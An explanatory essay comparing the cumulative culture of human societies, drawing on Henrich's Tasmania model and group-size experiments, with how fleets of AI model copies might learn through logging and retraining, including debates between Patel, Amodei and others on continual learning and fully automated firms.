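# Cumulative culture as a model for how fleets of AI systems learn

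## The two kinds of learning being compared

Cumulative culture is knowledge that a population builds up over generations until it has skills and tools that no individual could have worked out alone. Many researchers in cultural evolution, the study of how knowledge and customs spread and change, credit it with the success of humans over other animals. Some writers on AI expect AI systems to learn in a similar way. A company runs a very large number of copies of one model, the copies sometimes solve problems they meet in their work, and the company trains its next model on the record. The idea matters for forecasts of how capable and dangerous AI will become, because a well-known argument for expecting slow progress starts from the fact that an AI model in use does not retain what it learns from its work.

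### How a population of people learns

In individual learning, which some papers call asocial learning, a person finds something out through her own trial and error or reasoning. In social learning, she learns it from what others know or do. An engineer at a phone company learns individually if she fits a thinner battery, sees it overheat and puts the old one back. She learns socially if she reads a colleague's report on that battery, or takes a competitor's phone apart to see how it stays cool.

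*Cumulative Culture*, an encyclopedia entry by Maxime Derex (2026), gives the smartphone as one example of something no single person could invent. The radio, the battery, the touch screen and the software each have a long line of contributors, most of whom never met. Their work is connected by the ratchet effect. A mechanical ratchet lets a wheel turn forward and stops it from slipping back. In the same way, once somebody has found a useful change and others have taken it up, the population tends to keep it, and the next generation starts from there. The designer of next year's phone begins with this year's phone, so she doesn't have to reinvent the touch screen. A "generation" here need not mean parents and children; it can be each year's intake of new engineers.

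A population can lose knowledge when it becomes too small or isolated, or when learners lose contact with the people who know, as the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues happened in Tasmania. How much knowledge gets passed on depends partly on copying fidelity, meaning how much of a skill survives when one learner copies it from another. Faithful copying preserves bad habits along with good ones, so a population also needs variation in what learners know and try, and some way of picking the better variants. One way is success-biased copying, which Derex calls payoff-biased learning, where people tend to learn from those who visibly do well. They can copy a practice without understanding why it works, so the population's methods can improve beyond what any member could explain. Larger and better connected populations have more variants to pick from and lose less knowledge. Henrich and his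 colleague Michael Muthukrishna call such a population a collective brain.

Parts of the human theory are also unsettled. People may not need high-fidelity copying to learn to make simple tools, if they can work out how to make them from the finished object. Researchers also disagree about what makes a culture cumulative. The usual test is whether improvements add up across generations, but Derex reports recent proposals to look instead for open-endedness, the capacity to keep producing new and more varied things. The choice of test would matter for AI, because a series of models that got steadily better at a fixed list of tasks would pass the first test but could fail the second.

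### Weights, fleets and retraining

The AI systems discussed here are mostly large language models, programs such as ChatGPT and Claude that a developer trains on huge amounts of text and then on practice tasks. Each is a network of simple units, and every connection between two units has a number, called its weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the other. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them until the network gives useful output. The weights store what the model has learned.

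Once a developer releases a model, its weights normally stay fixed, even when users praise or correct its answers, as the AI news outlet Transformer explains in *Teaching AI to learn*. The main reason is that a network trained on new material tends to overwrite what it learned before. Researchers saw this effect in small networks more than 35 years ago and named it catastrophic forgetting. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* reviews findings which suggest that the problem may not be fundamental, but developers have other reasons to keep the weights fixed. If every user's feedback changed them, hostile users could teach a public model to be racist. Separate weights for each user would be expensive, since a server now answers many users together from one shared set. Safety testing also relies on people using the same model that passed the tests, and the computer scientist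 Yejin Choi has warned that the tests may not hold for a model that keeps learning after release.

A model with fixed weights can still adapt within a session. Its context window, the text it can take into account at once, may hold hundreds of pages, and it can pick up a notation or a writing style from a few examples. It loses this adaptation when the session ends. The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this with anterograde amnesia, in which patients keep their old memories but form no new ones. Such patients cope by keeping diaries. Similarly, AI developers have built software that saves summaries, instruction files and notes and gives them to the model in the next session. A returning user sees something like memory, although the weights haven't changed.

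Researchers are trying to achieve continual learning, a system's lasting improvement from its own experience while in use. In a preprint of November 2026, researchers at six US universities let a model with 27 billion weights edit some of them. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), the best session raised its accuracy on 490 unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The model withdrew its edit at the end of five of the eight sessions reported under that protocol. Each session started from the original weights, so gains did not accumulate across sessions as they do in the ratchet effect of cultural evolution. Nobody had yet replicated the result.

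A fleet is all the running copies of one model, or of a developer's family of models. Copies of the same model share the same weights and differ only in the tasks and text in front of them. No copy learns anything lasting from its work, but the developer can learn from all of them. Each task leaves a record of what the user asked and what the copy did, and perhaps a test result or a correction. The developer logs these records, as far as its agreements with customers allow, and selects those worth learning from. It uses them to update the model's weights or train a successor, then tests and releases the new model. The fleet now runs on the new weights, and its work produces the next batch of records.

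A given mistake may not make it round this loop. *Next AI advantage will be continuous improvement*, an opinion piece in Hindustan Times, gives the example of a shop's AI agent that treats a damaged item as a change of mind and applies the wrong refund policy. A human colleague corrects the case, but nobody turns the correction into a change to the system, so the agent makes the same mistake on a nearly identical claim weeks later. The start-up Trajectory sells a way to close that gap. According to Inc. Russia, a client connects a freely available model to its own applications and collects data on how well the model performs, and the platform automatically retrains the model on that data. Two clients use it to train models in contract analysis and company valuation. Each firm runs the loop on its own version of a model, but a large developer could run it over everybody's work at once.

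The cost of each turn of the loop depends on the method. Transformer describes developers retraining a model on all the old and new data, which is slow and expensive. It also lists cheaper methods, such as mixing some old data in with the new, or adding a small set of trainable weights on top of the frozen ones, though adding weights works poorly for large changes of skill.

### The argument from missing continual learning

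In June 2025, the AI podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the best-known argument that fixed weights hold AI back, calling the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" (Patel, 2025). He argued that people are useful at work less because of raw intelligence than because they build up context, examine their own failures and collect small improvements as they practise. A user can rewrite a model's instructions, but its abilities do not change.

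Patel illustrates the point with a child learning the saxophone, who blows into it, listens and adjusts. Suppose instead that each student gets one attempt. After her first mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong for the next student, who tries to play Charlie Parker from the notes without any practice. However good the notes become, nobody learns the saxophone. Patel thinks that improving a model through written instructions is like this, and that saved summaries don't solve the problem because they often omit the reasons behind a decision. He concluded that if AI progress had stopped that month, less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would have disappeared.

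His evidence was limited to about a hundred hours of trying to build tools for his podcast, using models that he rated five out of ten at simple editing tasks. Those models date from mid-2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The structural claim has held up better, since developers still release models with fixed weights.

Sceptics can extend the argument to the dangers of AI, since a system that cannot become good at a long and unfamiliar job presumably cannot run a laboratory or outmanoeuvre a government either. This holds only if the dangerous acts require skills a system would have to learn on the job, and Patel does not go that far. He lowered his expectations for the next few years and put even odds on AI that learns on the job as well as a person by 2032, but still thought it sensible to prepare for a misaligned superhuman AI in 2028.

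Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops Claude, answered him twice that summer. In July, on the Big Technology Podcast (2025), he argued that the limit matters less than it seems, because ten million Nobel-winning biologists who could no longer absorb a new textbook would still make a great many breakthroughs. In August, on the podcast Cheeky Pint, he denied that the ability is missing. He said it is "present a little bit" because models learn within the context, and that developers could lengthen the context, train models to learn better from it, or update the weights while it is open. He likened the belief in a fundamental barrier to vitalism, the 19th-century idea that living things are made of a different kind of matter.

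The vitalism comparison may explain why people are drawn to believe in a barrier, but it gives no evidence that there is none, and Amodei sells the product under discussion. His point about context is more substantial. Patel had granted that models improve in the middle of a session but complained that the improvement doesn't last, so Amodei's answer works only if a context can cover the months it takes to learn a job. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (February 2026), Amodei estimated that a million tokens (word-sized pieces of text) would take a human days or weeks to read. Patel's example was a video editor six months into the job. Amodei replied that programmers don't complain that the model is new to their code, since it can read all of the code at once. Patel objected that few other jobs have such a complete written record.

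Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave a different view in a comment on Patel's post. He suspects that people learn at work mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, and that models could learn the same way through reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. Current models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but Greenblatt regards both as differences of degree.

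### The population reply

Another reply accepts that no copy learns but argues that the fleet still might. In the human theory, the ratchet works across a population. An engineer's own learning stops when she retires, but phones keep improving because others have taken up what she found. A fleet might learn in a similar way. Each copy forgets its day's work, but the developer keeps the records, and the next model starts with whatever retraining drew from them.

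In the saxophone analogy, the teacher now changes the next student, using recordings of all the earlier students' attempts, instead of handing over notes. Patel's objection to written notes does not apply here, but his other objection does. He argues that his editors got good by noticing many small things for themselves, without anybody building special training exercises for each part of the work.

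Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, described in another comment on the post how retraining could gradually become continual learning. Developers would add a training run on fresh data every week and later every day, and a growing share of that data would come from work on the job. Amodei took a similar position in February 2026, saying that models learn "from more data" rather than over one model's lifetime, and that they keep a skill once they have it. But he was speaking of training in general, which mostly uses text and practice tasks that developers assemble beforehand, and a fleet's own work is only one possible source of data.

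Patel offers a more dramatic version, about future systems. Once AIs can learn on the job, he writes, they will be able to "amalgamate their learnings across all their copies", so that one AI in effect learns every job in the world. He has since developed this idea into a case for merged AI workers. His prediction depends on the ability he complains AIs now lack. The reply about today's fleets assumes only logging and periodic retraining, but the learning it describes is more limited. It is slow, because a copy that makes a mistake on Monday will keep making it until the next release. It also suits some kinds of knowledge better than others. Ten thousand editing sessions could teach a model to edit, but they will not teach it what one podcaster's audience likes, which is what Patel wanted his tools to learn.

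The delay makes danger harder to assess, because someone who watched a single copy for a month would see no lasting learning, while the fleet's abilities could be rising from one release to the next.

Whether the reply works depends on how closely a fleet resembles a society. The table pairs the main terms, and its last column shows where writers disagree.

| | Human society | Fleet | In dispute? |
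|---|---|---|---|
| Learner | A person | One running copy, or the model behind all of them | Yes: which of the two |
| Generation | A cohort that learns from those before it; cohorts overlap for decades | One released model, with a successor after some months | Little |
| Copying | Imitation, teaching, reading | Exact duplication of weights; retraining on logged work | Yes: how much experience gets through |
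| Variation | People differ in knowledge, aims and surroundings | Copies share weights and differ in task and context | Yes: whether this is enough |
| Selection | Many learners, each choosing whom to copy, often the successful | The developer filters the data, sets the training and tests the result | Yes: whether one chooser can do the work of many |
| Store of knowledge | Memories, habits, books, tools, institutions | Weights, plus notes, logs and code outside them | Yes: whether a fleet adds to what it took from people |

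Copying has two entries for the fleet because it covers two very different operations. A developer starts another copy of a model by duplicating its weights, which loses nothing and is far more faithful than any human teaching. But duplication spreads only what the weights already contain. Anything a copy discovered at work last week has to reach the next model through logs, filters and a training run, and it can be lost at each stage.

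## The evidence that shared knowledge explains human success

The comparison between a fleet and a society rests on the claim that shared knowledge explains human success. Researchers still debate that claim. Joseph Henrich made the best-known case for it in his 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success* and a public lecture of the same name. He argues that cumulative culture explains human success far better than individual cleverness does, and that much of what looks like cleverness is itself learned from others, including number systems, words and the idea of a wheel or a spring.

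Henrich built on the work of Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who lead what other researchers call the California school of cultural evolution. In 2011 the three published a paper on the "cultural niche", a niche being the way of life to which a species has adapted. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* describes the idea behind it, which is that the people who invent and select ideas need only fairly weak intelligence, as long as they keep at it for generations. Even paper clips and dinner forks went through a series of poorer versions. Supporters of a rival view hold that humans occupy a "cognitive niche" and get by mainly by thinking.

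### Stranded explorers

Henrich's main example is the explorer who starves where local people eat well. *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human* (Henrich, 2023) describes Lieutenant Isaac Strain, whose party of 27 Americans set out across the Isthmus of Darien in Panama in 1854, against the advice of the indigenous Cuna. They were experienced frontiersmen, but when their fishhook broke they could not make another, and they also failed to make spears, weirs and canoes. They poisoned themselves with plants and animals, including a deadly toad, and lived mostly on palm nuts, whose acid damaged their teeth. Six men died before a British survey team with Cuna guides and canoes found the rest. The Cuna had prospered in that forest for centuries at least, and so had monkeys with much smaller brains.

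Henrich's lecture gives the example of the Burke and Wills expedition of 1860, which became trapped at Cooper's Creek in Australia. The explorers could not hunt or fish. They lived on fish from the local Aboriginal people and on nardoo, a fern they had seen the locals make into bread. Without the right preparation, nardoo is hard to digest and contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. Aboriginal cooks ground the fern, leached it in water and heated it, and some ate it with a mussel shell as a spoon. Henrich says any local adolescent could have fed the party.

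People who have such knowledge often cannot explain it. Traditional cooks in the Americas add wood ash to corn meal, and the alkali in the ash releases niacin, a vitamin that prevents the disease pellagra. When researchers asked about the ash, the cooks said it was a custom and wasn't necessary. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of Henrich's book reports that when Europeans adopted corn without the treatment, three million Americans fell ill with pellagra and up to a hundred thousand died, by official statistics. Scientists did not work out which vitamins were involved until 1937.

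These stories make it hard to believe that a few clever people can quickly replace a society's knowledge. They are much weaker evidence about how the society acquired it. Strain's men had weeks or months, while the Cuna had centuries, which they could have used for reasoning as well as blind trial and error. The sample is also biased, because a collection of stories about starvation would leave out expeditions that fed themselves competently. Commenters on the Slate Star Codex review disputed several of the passages it quoted from the book as misleading or false, and some readers concluded that they could not trust the rest. Others objected that anecdotes picked because they fit a theory of human evolution cannot establish it. That objection seems right, so the thesis needs more systematic evidence.

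### Children and apes

If humans simply have more general intelligence than apes, small children should beat apes at every kind of problem. If the human advantage lies in learning from others, children who have not yet been to school should do about as well as apes on problems involving objects and much better on social ones. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested these predictions on 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half.

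Each participant did the same 16 tasks, which took three to five hours spread over several days. In the ten tasks about the physical world, participants had to do things like track a hidden reward as it moved, choose the larger of two amounts, or use a stick to pull in something out of reach. The other six tested social skills, such as solving a puzzle after watching someone else solve it, following a person's gaze, or working out what someone was trying and failing to do.

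On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% right, and the orangutans got 59%. The chimpanzees did better than the children on the task with the stick. On the social tasks, the children got about 74% right, and the two ape species got between 33% and 36%. The absolute scores mean little, because participants could guess on some tasks and not on others, but the gap between the children and the apes was much larger on the social tasks than on the physical ones.

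The result fits Henrich's thesis well, but the reason for it is less certain. A human ran every test, so the apes had to learn from and communicate with another species, though they had grown up in close contact with people. The children had been using language for about a year. Clarke and Heyes (2017) suggest in *The swashbuckling anthropologist*, a review of Henrich's book, that children may learn better from others because they have stronger general-purpose learning abilities and have grown up surrounded by culture. If so, the result does not require an inborn talent specifically for culture.

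The children's age also limits what the test can show. Adults far outdo apes at physical problems, and Herrmann and colleagues attribute this largely to the knowledge children later absorb from their group. But a human brain is about three times the size of an ape's, and children of two and a half still have a lot of growing to do. A test at one age cannot separate the later effects of culture from those of brain growth.

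### How an island could lose its skills

Henrich put his claim about populations into a formula, which makes it more exact than his claim about individuals. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), he set out to explain why Tasmanians had so few kinds of tool. People reached Tasmania about 34,000 years ago, probably on foot from Australia, and the rising sea cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including nets, boomerangs and spear-throwers.

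The archaeological record suggests that the Tasmanians had once had more. At a site called Rocky Cape, stone tools outnumbered bone tools by three to one 7,000 years ago and by fifteen to one 3,000 years later, and by about 3,500 years ago bone tools had disappeared. Fish once supplied perhaps a fifth of the islanders' meat, but by 3,800 years ago there were no fish bones in the record, and the Tasmanians whom Europeans met found the idea of eating fish disgusting. One archaeologist thinks that the early fish bones came from the stomachs of seals. Henrich replies that his argument doesn't depend on fishing, since it would be equally puzzling if a people living by the sea had never learned to fish. (The Slate Star Codex review says that the Tasmanians seem to have lost the ability to make fire as well. Fire does not appear in the list of probable losses at the head of Henrich's paper.)

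His model has N learners, each with some level of skill at, say, making nets. Everyone tries to copy the most skilled person, but they do so imperfectly. Learners typically end up worse than the master by an amount α, because they can see what she does but must guess at much of what she knows. They also differ from one another by a spread β, because each makes different guesses and mistakes, and occasionally a mistake is an improvement. Each learner's skill is a random draw from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail, which here peaks α below the master's skill.

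The change in average skill from one generation to the next follows from this curve. In a group of N people whose skills are spread in this way, the best person stands on average β ln N above the group's mean, where ln is the natural logarithm. The people who copy her lose α, but the long upper tail lifts their average by 0.577β (0.577 is a mathematical constant named after Euler). So the average skill changes by

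−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Average skill rises when the group is large enough for its best member to make up for what everyone loses in copying. Setting the change in average skill to zero gives the smallest group that can keep a skill, N = e^(α/β − 0.577). This threshold depends only on the ratio α/β, so the ratio measures how hard the skill is to learn.

| Difficulty (α/β) | Chance that a learner outdoes the master | Learners needed to hold the skill | Could 800 to 1,000 learners hold it? |
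|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 150 | 83 | Yes |
| 6 | 1 in 400 | 227 | Yes |
| 7 | 1 in 1,100 | 616 | Yes |
| 8 | 1 in 3,000 | 1,670 | No |
| 9 | 1 in 8,100 | 4,550 | No |

The last column uses Henrich's estimate for Tasmania. He started with 4,000 inhabitants at European contact. He assumed that men and women learned different crafts and excluded children, leaving 1,000 learners. He then excluded older people, who rarely take up new practices, leaving 800.

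If β is 1 and a skill has an α of 8, a pool of 4,000 learners improves the skill by about 0.87 each generation, while a pool of 1,000 loses about 0.52. With an α of 7, both groups improve, the smaller one more slowly. Henrich argues that isolation shrank the islanders' pool of learners below the threshold for only the harder skills, which is why their stone tools became finer over the same millennia in which their bone tools disappeared. The argument still holds if people usually copy their parents and only sometimes copy the island's best craftsman. Skills then change more slowly, but the threshold stays the same.

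Henrich had no measurements of α or β for any real tool, though he said he hoped that experimental archaeologists would estimate them. In his model, the Tasmanian population was large enough to keep a skill with an α/β ratio of 7 but too small with a ratio of 8, and no archaeological evidence shows that making a bone tool had a ratio of 8. If the ratio was 6, then 227 learners were enough and the islanders should have kept the skill. The model therefore shows how isolation could have caused the losses, but it can't show that isolation did cause them.

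The results of such models also depend on how complexity is defined. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, reworked them using a definition from the economist Herbert Simon that concerns how the parts of a thing interact. Population size then did much less to sustain a culture, and they found that the available evidence could not settle which definition was right.

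Some archaeologists explain Tasmania's missing tools as sensible choices by individuals. Perhaps grease and ochre on the skin kept people warmer than wet clothes would have, or fishing was not worth the effort when there were seals and seabirds to eat. Henrich responds by comparing the Tasmanians with the peoples of Tierra del Fuego, who lived further south in a similarly cold and windy place and ate similar animals. The Fuegians had bows, nets, barbed spears, sewn capes and bark canoes, and one of their arrows took 14 steps and seven different tools to make. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and kept in touch with larger groups to the north. The comparison is a good answer to the argument from climate, but it adds only one more case to the argument from population, and the two places may differ in other ways.

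Researchers also dispute whether Tasmanian technology declined at all. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* cites a more recent review of the archaeology, according to which the islanders lost simple bone tools but went on to make more complex things, including stone tools, clothes and canoes. Henrich knew about the clothes and canoes but was less impressed by them. The clothes were single wallaby skins tied on with scraps, and the canoes were rafts that women often pulled along while swimming beside them. The dispute is therefore partly about how to rate the complexity of objects that both sides agree the islanders made.

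### Do larger groups have better tools?

If Henrich is right, societies with more people should generally have more and better tools. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd tested this in ten Pacific island societies, where the sea makes it fairly clear who belongs to which population. They compared the tools people used to get food from the sea. Henrich reports in his lecture that larger populations had more kinds of tools (a coefficient of 0.706) and more complex ones (0.805). Chance alone would produce links that strong about 2% and 0.5% of the time, respectively. The pattern held when Kline and Boyd allowed for ecological differences. But with only ten societies, one or two unusual islands could change the result.

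Larger surveys have produced mixed results. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* covers 40 small-scale societies that grow or herd their food. Population size accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% in the total number of parts in them. The risk of running out of food, the main rival explanation, had no significant effect. An earlier comparison by Mark Collard and colleagues found a similar link with population size among 45 food-producing societies, but not among 34 hunter-gatherer societies.

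Among hunter-gatherers, risk seems to predict toolkits better than population size does, perhaps because people who would suffer most from a failed hunt make more specialised equipment. *Expanding the causal menu* quotes Collard and colleagues' count, in which more than two-thirds of the tests of the population hypothesis had failed to support it. Some archaeologists now doubt that population size explains any of the big changes in the prehistoric record. The evidence from hunter-gatherers is a serious problem for Henrich's account of Tasmania, because the Tasmanians were hunter-gatherers themselves. It is less damaging than the count suggests, since a threshold model does not predict a smooth rise in tools with population, and a census may be a poor guide to how many people learn from one another. But the hypothesis becomes very hard to test if its defenders rely on the second point without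 saying how to measure that number.

Michael Muthukrishna, Henrich and two colleagues ran two experiments, with 100 participants each, to test how the number of people one can learn from affects skill. In the first, beginners had to reproduce a picture using complicated image-editing software under a time limit. Each person then wrote up to two pages of advice for the next "generation" and earned money for the students' results as well as their own. Students saw the work and advice of either one predecessor or five. Henrich reports that by the tenth generation everyone with five teachers was more skilled than everyone with one. The second experiment started with experts, to imitate Tasmania. Skill declined in both conditions, but it fell more slowly and settled at a higher level where learners had five teachers.

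Maxime Derex and colleagues published another group-size experiment in the same month. It had 366 participants, all male students, according to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*. Nature reported that the two teams' work together showed that larger groups are better at maintaining and improving cultural knowledge. "Improving" seems too generous for the Derex study, which *Complexity and technological evolution* classes as evidence about whether groups can maintain a technology they already have, not whether they can make it more complex.

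Even that result is in dispute. Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed Derex's data and concluded that the larger groups performed worse than the smaller ones. Until it is clear which analysis is right, the experiment is weak evidence for either side. Kempe and Mesoudi, in *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, gave 80 people jigsaw puzzles and did find the expected benefit of larger groups.

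A study with paper planes found the opposite. Participants tried to make a plane fly as far as possible, either practising alone or after seeing the work of one, two or four people from the previous generation. Those with two or four planes to learn from saw more variety and better designs than those with one, as Henrich's model would predict, yet their planes did not improve over the generations. Planes did improve when participants saw only one earlier design, by about as much as when people worked alone. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, the researchers suggest that the extra designs may have overloaded people's working memory, making them worse at choosing what to copy.

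This is a problem for Henrich's formula, which assumes that everyone finds and copies the best person and that neither task gets harder as the group grows. Real learners have limited attention, so more teachers help only if learners can tell who is worth watching. The image-editing task may have made this easy, since the students could compare each teacher's picture with the target.

### Who or what picks the better practices

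Clarke and Heyes find it very reasonable to credit culture with human success, but they object that Henrich never explains how the process works inside people's heads. He defines cultural learning as a sophisticated kind of social learning in which people actively seek information from others. But young rats also seek out an adult that is eating and eat the same thing, which teaches them what is safe, so the definition is presumably broader than Henrich intends. He also emphasizes that people tend to copy those who are older or more successful, and behavior that is more common, but researchers have seen each of these habits in other animals too.

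Henrich treats the human talent for learning from others as a set of genetic adaptations. Heyes thinks that much of it may consist of "cognitive gadgets", abilities that children pick up from the people around them, as they do reading. The evidence on imitation gives her some support. A study tested more than 100 babies on 11 gestures at several ages up to nine weeks and found no sign that they imitated any of them. In a study of two-year-old twins, genes accounted for only 30% of the differences in how well children imitated. The twin result is weak evidence about whether the ability itself is inborn, because a trait that everyone inherits produces no differences between people. The result with babies is stronger evidence, although an ability can be genetic and still appear late.

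Clarke and Heyes' hardest question for Henrich is why good designs should spread faster than bad ones. Henrich argues that culture is smarter than the people in it, so he cannot say that people recognise a better hammer and copy it. He can say that they copy certain kinds of people, who happen to have better hammers, but then he has to explain why those people have them. Older people, for example, may have better tools because they have spent longer improving them by trial and error. In that case individual learning produced the improvement, and copying only spread it.

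In the interview *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*, Henrich told Patel how better ways of preparing food can spread without anybody understanding why they work. A family that happens to prepare its food more thoroughly will have healthier children, and neighbours who notice this will copy many of the family's habits, including its recipes. Patel doubted that anybody would notice an effect as small as that of the right spices. Henrich replied that small differences in whom people pay attention to are enough over a long period. A small benefit might take perhaps a thousand years to spread, while a large one might take decades. This explanation works for food because bad food makes people ill whether or not they understand why. It is less convincing for a better hammer, which does not make its owner visibly healthier.

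Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, is the best-known defender of the other view, that individual reasoning plays the larger part in human success. Clarke and Heyes place him among the evolutionary psychologists most interested in how people get information for themselves. *Psychedelics, Sociality, and Human Evolution* summarises the theory of the cognitive niche, which this view draws on. Human brains use a lot of energy, but evolution favoured them because the benefits of improvising solutions to new problems were greater. On this account, the arrow-makers of Tierra del Fuego had a long tradition because earlier arrow-makers had thought carefully about arrows.

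Henrich has evidence that much useful knowledge does not come from individual reasoning. Researchers asked Hadza hunters in Tanzania how their bows work. The hunters understood some of the mechanics, but they could not say what would happen with a different wood, because they had never tried one. Engineers built steam engines before anybody understood thermodynamics, though they still reasoned about valves and pressure and tested their ideas as they went. Neanderthals had larger brains than the people who replaced them, and their DNA suggests that they lived in much smaller groups, but Henrich accepts that nobody knows what gave the newcomers their advantage.

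In Henrich's own formula, the spread β covers every way a learner can end up better than her teacher, whether by luck or by reasoning. If people can reason well enough to recover what they missed while copying, α, the difficulty of the skill, falls as well. Lowering that difficulty from 8 to 7 does as much for a society as multiplying its learners by 2.7. A society can therefore make up for a small population with cleverer members, and the formula alone doesn't show whether humans relied on numbers or cleverness. Boyd and Richerson also give individual creativity and selective imitation a key role in how traditions improve. The two camps are therefore closer than their slogans suggest, and they disagree mostly about how often people understood what they were doing.

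### How much survives

Even Henrich's most critical reviewers accept that people depend on inherited knowledge. Supporters of the cognitive niche can accept it too, because the best reasoner in the world would still starve in Darien if she had to invent fishing before she could eat.

His claim about population size needs qualifying. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact* calls it prominent but highly debated, and notes a suggestion that it may apply better to food-producing societies than to hunter-gatherers. The surveys seem to support that suggestion. Larger populations of farmers and herders tend to have more and better tools, but hunter-gatherers mostly don't fit the pattern. The Tasmanian case, which made the idea famous, is now some of the weaker evidence for it, partly for that reason and partly because it is unclear how much the Tasmanians lost. In experiments, extra teachers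 help some learners and overwhelm others.

Newer research treats individual ability as a condition for culture, so the contrast in Henrich's lecture, where he sums up the secret of human success with the line "It's not our intelligence," has not held up. In the model in *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning*, social learning takes hold only among agents of middling ability. Agents who know too little behave too unreliably to be worth copying, and agents who know enough have little need to copy. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* similarly argues that people rarely learn skills purely socially or purely individually. Trial and error works best inside an arrangement such as an apprenticeship, where a beginner spoils her own materials while somebody who knows the craft is there to correct her.

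## The view that a fleet is a larger collective brain

If humans succeeded because they were numerous and well connected, a population of AIs might do better on both counts. A company can run more copies of a model than the number of people it could hire, and copies can exchange knowledge in ways that brains cannot. Dwarkesh Patel has made the fullest case for this view, drawing on Henrich's work. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has a separate argument for why digital copies share knowledge well.

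### A firm made of copies

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel imagines a company in which AIs do every job, including the chief executive's. He means future AIs that can do basically anything a human can, and says he isn't predicting what GPT-5, then unreleased, would do. He thinks people underestimate such a company because they picture everyone having one very smart assistant and overlook the advantages AIs would have as a group. He is only 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how these firms will work.

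Companies struggle to find and train talented people. An automated firm would need to train only one excellent AI engineer, and could then run a million copies. Since it would pay for the training only once, it could afford to give the AI far more expertise than any human employee gets. It could also copy whole teams, and Patel suggests copying a group like the one that built PayPal to work on a thousand projects at once. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't oversee 200,000 employees himself, but copies of an "AI Sundar" could replace all 30,000 of the company's middle managers.

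This part of the argument assumes an AI as good as Google's best engineers, which is the hardest thing to build. If such an AI existed, the argument would be hard to fault, because developers can already copy a model's weights perfectly.

To build up new knowledge, the firm would also have to gather what the copies learn at work. Patel imagines a central "mega-Sundar" that sends out specialised copies of itself and reabsorbs what they have learned, much as Tesla's driving software learns from its customers' cars. He expects the firm to gather this knowledge through written summaries, direct exchange of the models' internal states, or edits that store a specific insight in the weights. He writes that even unspoken know-how from millions of copies would be "perfectly preserved, shared, and given due consideration". Knowledge cannot be copied directly between human brains, so teaching someone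 a job takes years or decades. Patel suspects that this is why top achievers in many fields are getting older.

Patel quotes Henrich's *The WEIRDest People in the World*, which says that societies differ in how innovative they are largely because of "the fluidity with which information diffuses through a population of engaged minds". Patel adds that thousands of years of history suggest population size is the key input for how fast a society comes up with ideas. An automated firm would have a huge population and perfect knowledge transfer. Patel put this idea to Henrich in their interview, saying that humans would look to the firm's AIs like the isolated people of Tasmania.

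The claim about population size is stronger than the evidence allows, since the pattern holds fairly well for farmers and herders but mostly fails for hunter-gatherers. Patel's argument may not need that claim, though. In Henrich's formula for Tasmania, more copies would raise N, the number of learners, and better transfer would lower α, the amount of skill lost in copying. For a skill with an α of 8 and a β of 1, average skill falls by about 0.52 per generation with 1,000 learners and rises by about 6.4 with a million. With only 1,000 learners but no copying loss, it rises by about 7.5, so for a skill this hard, perfect transfer helps more than a thousandfold increase in population.

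However, the formula doesn't carry over easily to AIs, because β partly measures the lucky mistakes that people make when they copy. A firm that got rid of copying errors would need some other source of variation. Henrich told Patel that AI "holds great potential for expanding the collective brain", but he too worried about losing useful mistakes.

### Choosing among whole teams

Patel thinks the greatest difference between human and AI firms will be how well they can evolve. He quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who asks why exceptional companies don't clone themselves and take over every market. Branwen answers that companies are made of people, whom nobody can copy. Many companies can't preserve their culture as employees leave. If everyone at SpaceX were an AI, Patel told Henrich, its owner could make 1,000 copies of the company and set them to work on every hardware problem in the world.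 The owner could also copy a team with a different culture, or try a different way for the board to make decisions, and see which did better.

This is success-biased copying applied to organisations, and it could work better than the human version. People who imitate a famous start-up have seen it succeed only once, so they can't tell how much of its success was luck. An owner who had run the same team of AI systems on a hundred projects would have a much better idea.

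The owner would still need a reliable measure of success. Branwen argues that a company's internal planning has to be checked against something outside it, which in a market economy is profit and loss. That signal is slow but hard for the company to manipulate. Patel accepts that a firm that grew too large could lose touch with market realities. He also warns that the AIs running the firm would know everything about it, while its shareholders would know no more than they do now. The shareholders would therefore struggle to judge which practices deserved copying.

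Patel raises another doubt about perfect transfer in his footnotes. He suggests that AIs might do better to keep communicating in discrete symbols, such as words, because a narrow channel forces the sender to compress a lot of detail into an insight. Someone also has to sort through what millions of copies have learned, and the paper-plane experiment suggests that extra examples can overwhelm a learner. Patel's answer is that an AI manager's capacity would be limited only by the number of chips it ran on.

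### Hinton on sharing weights

Patel mostly assumes that AIs will be able to merge what they learn, while Hinton explains how they can. Hinton won a Nobel Prize in Physics and helped introduce backpropagation, the standard method for working out how each weight in a network should change.

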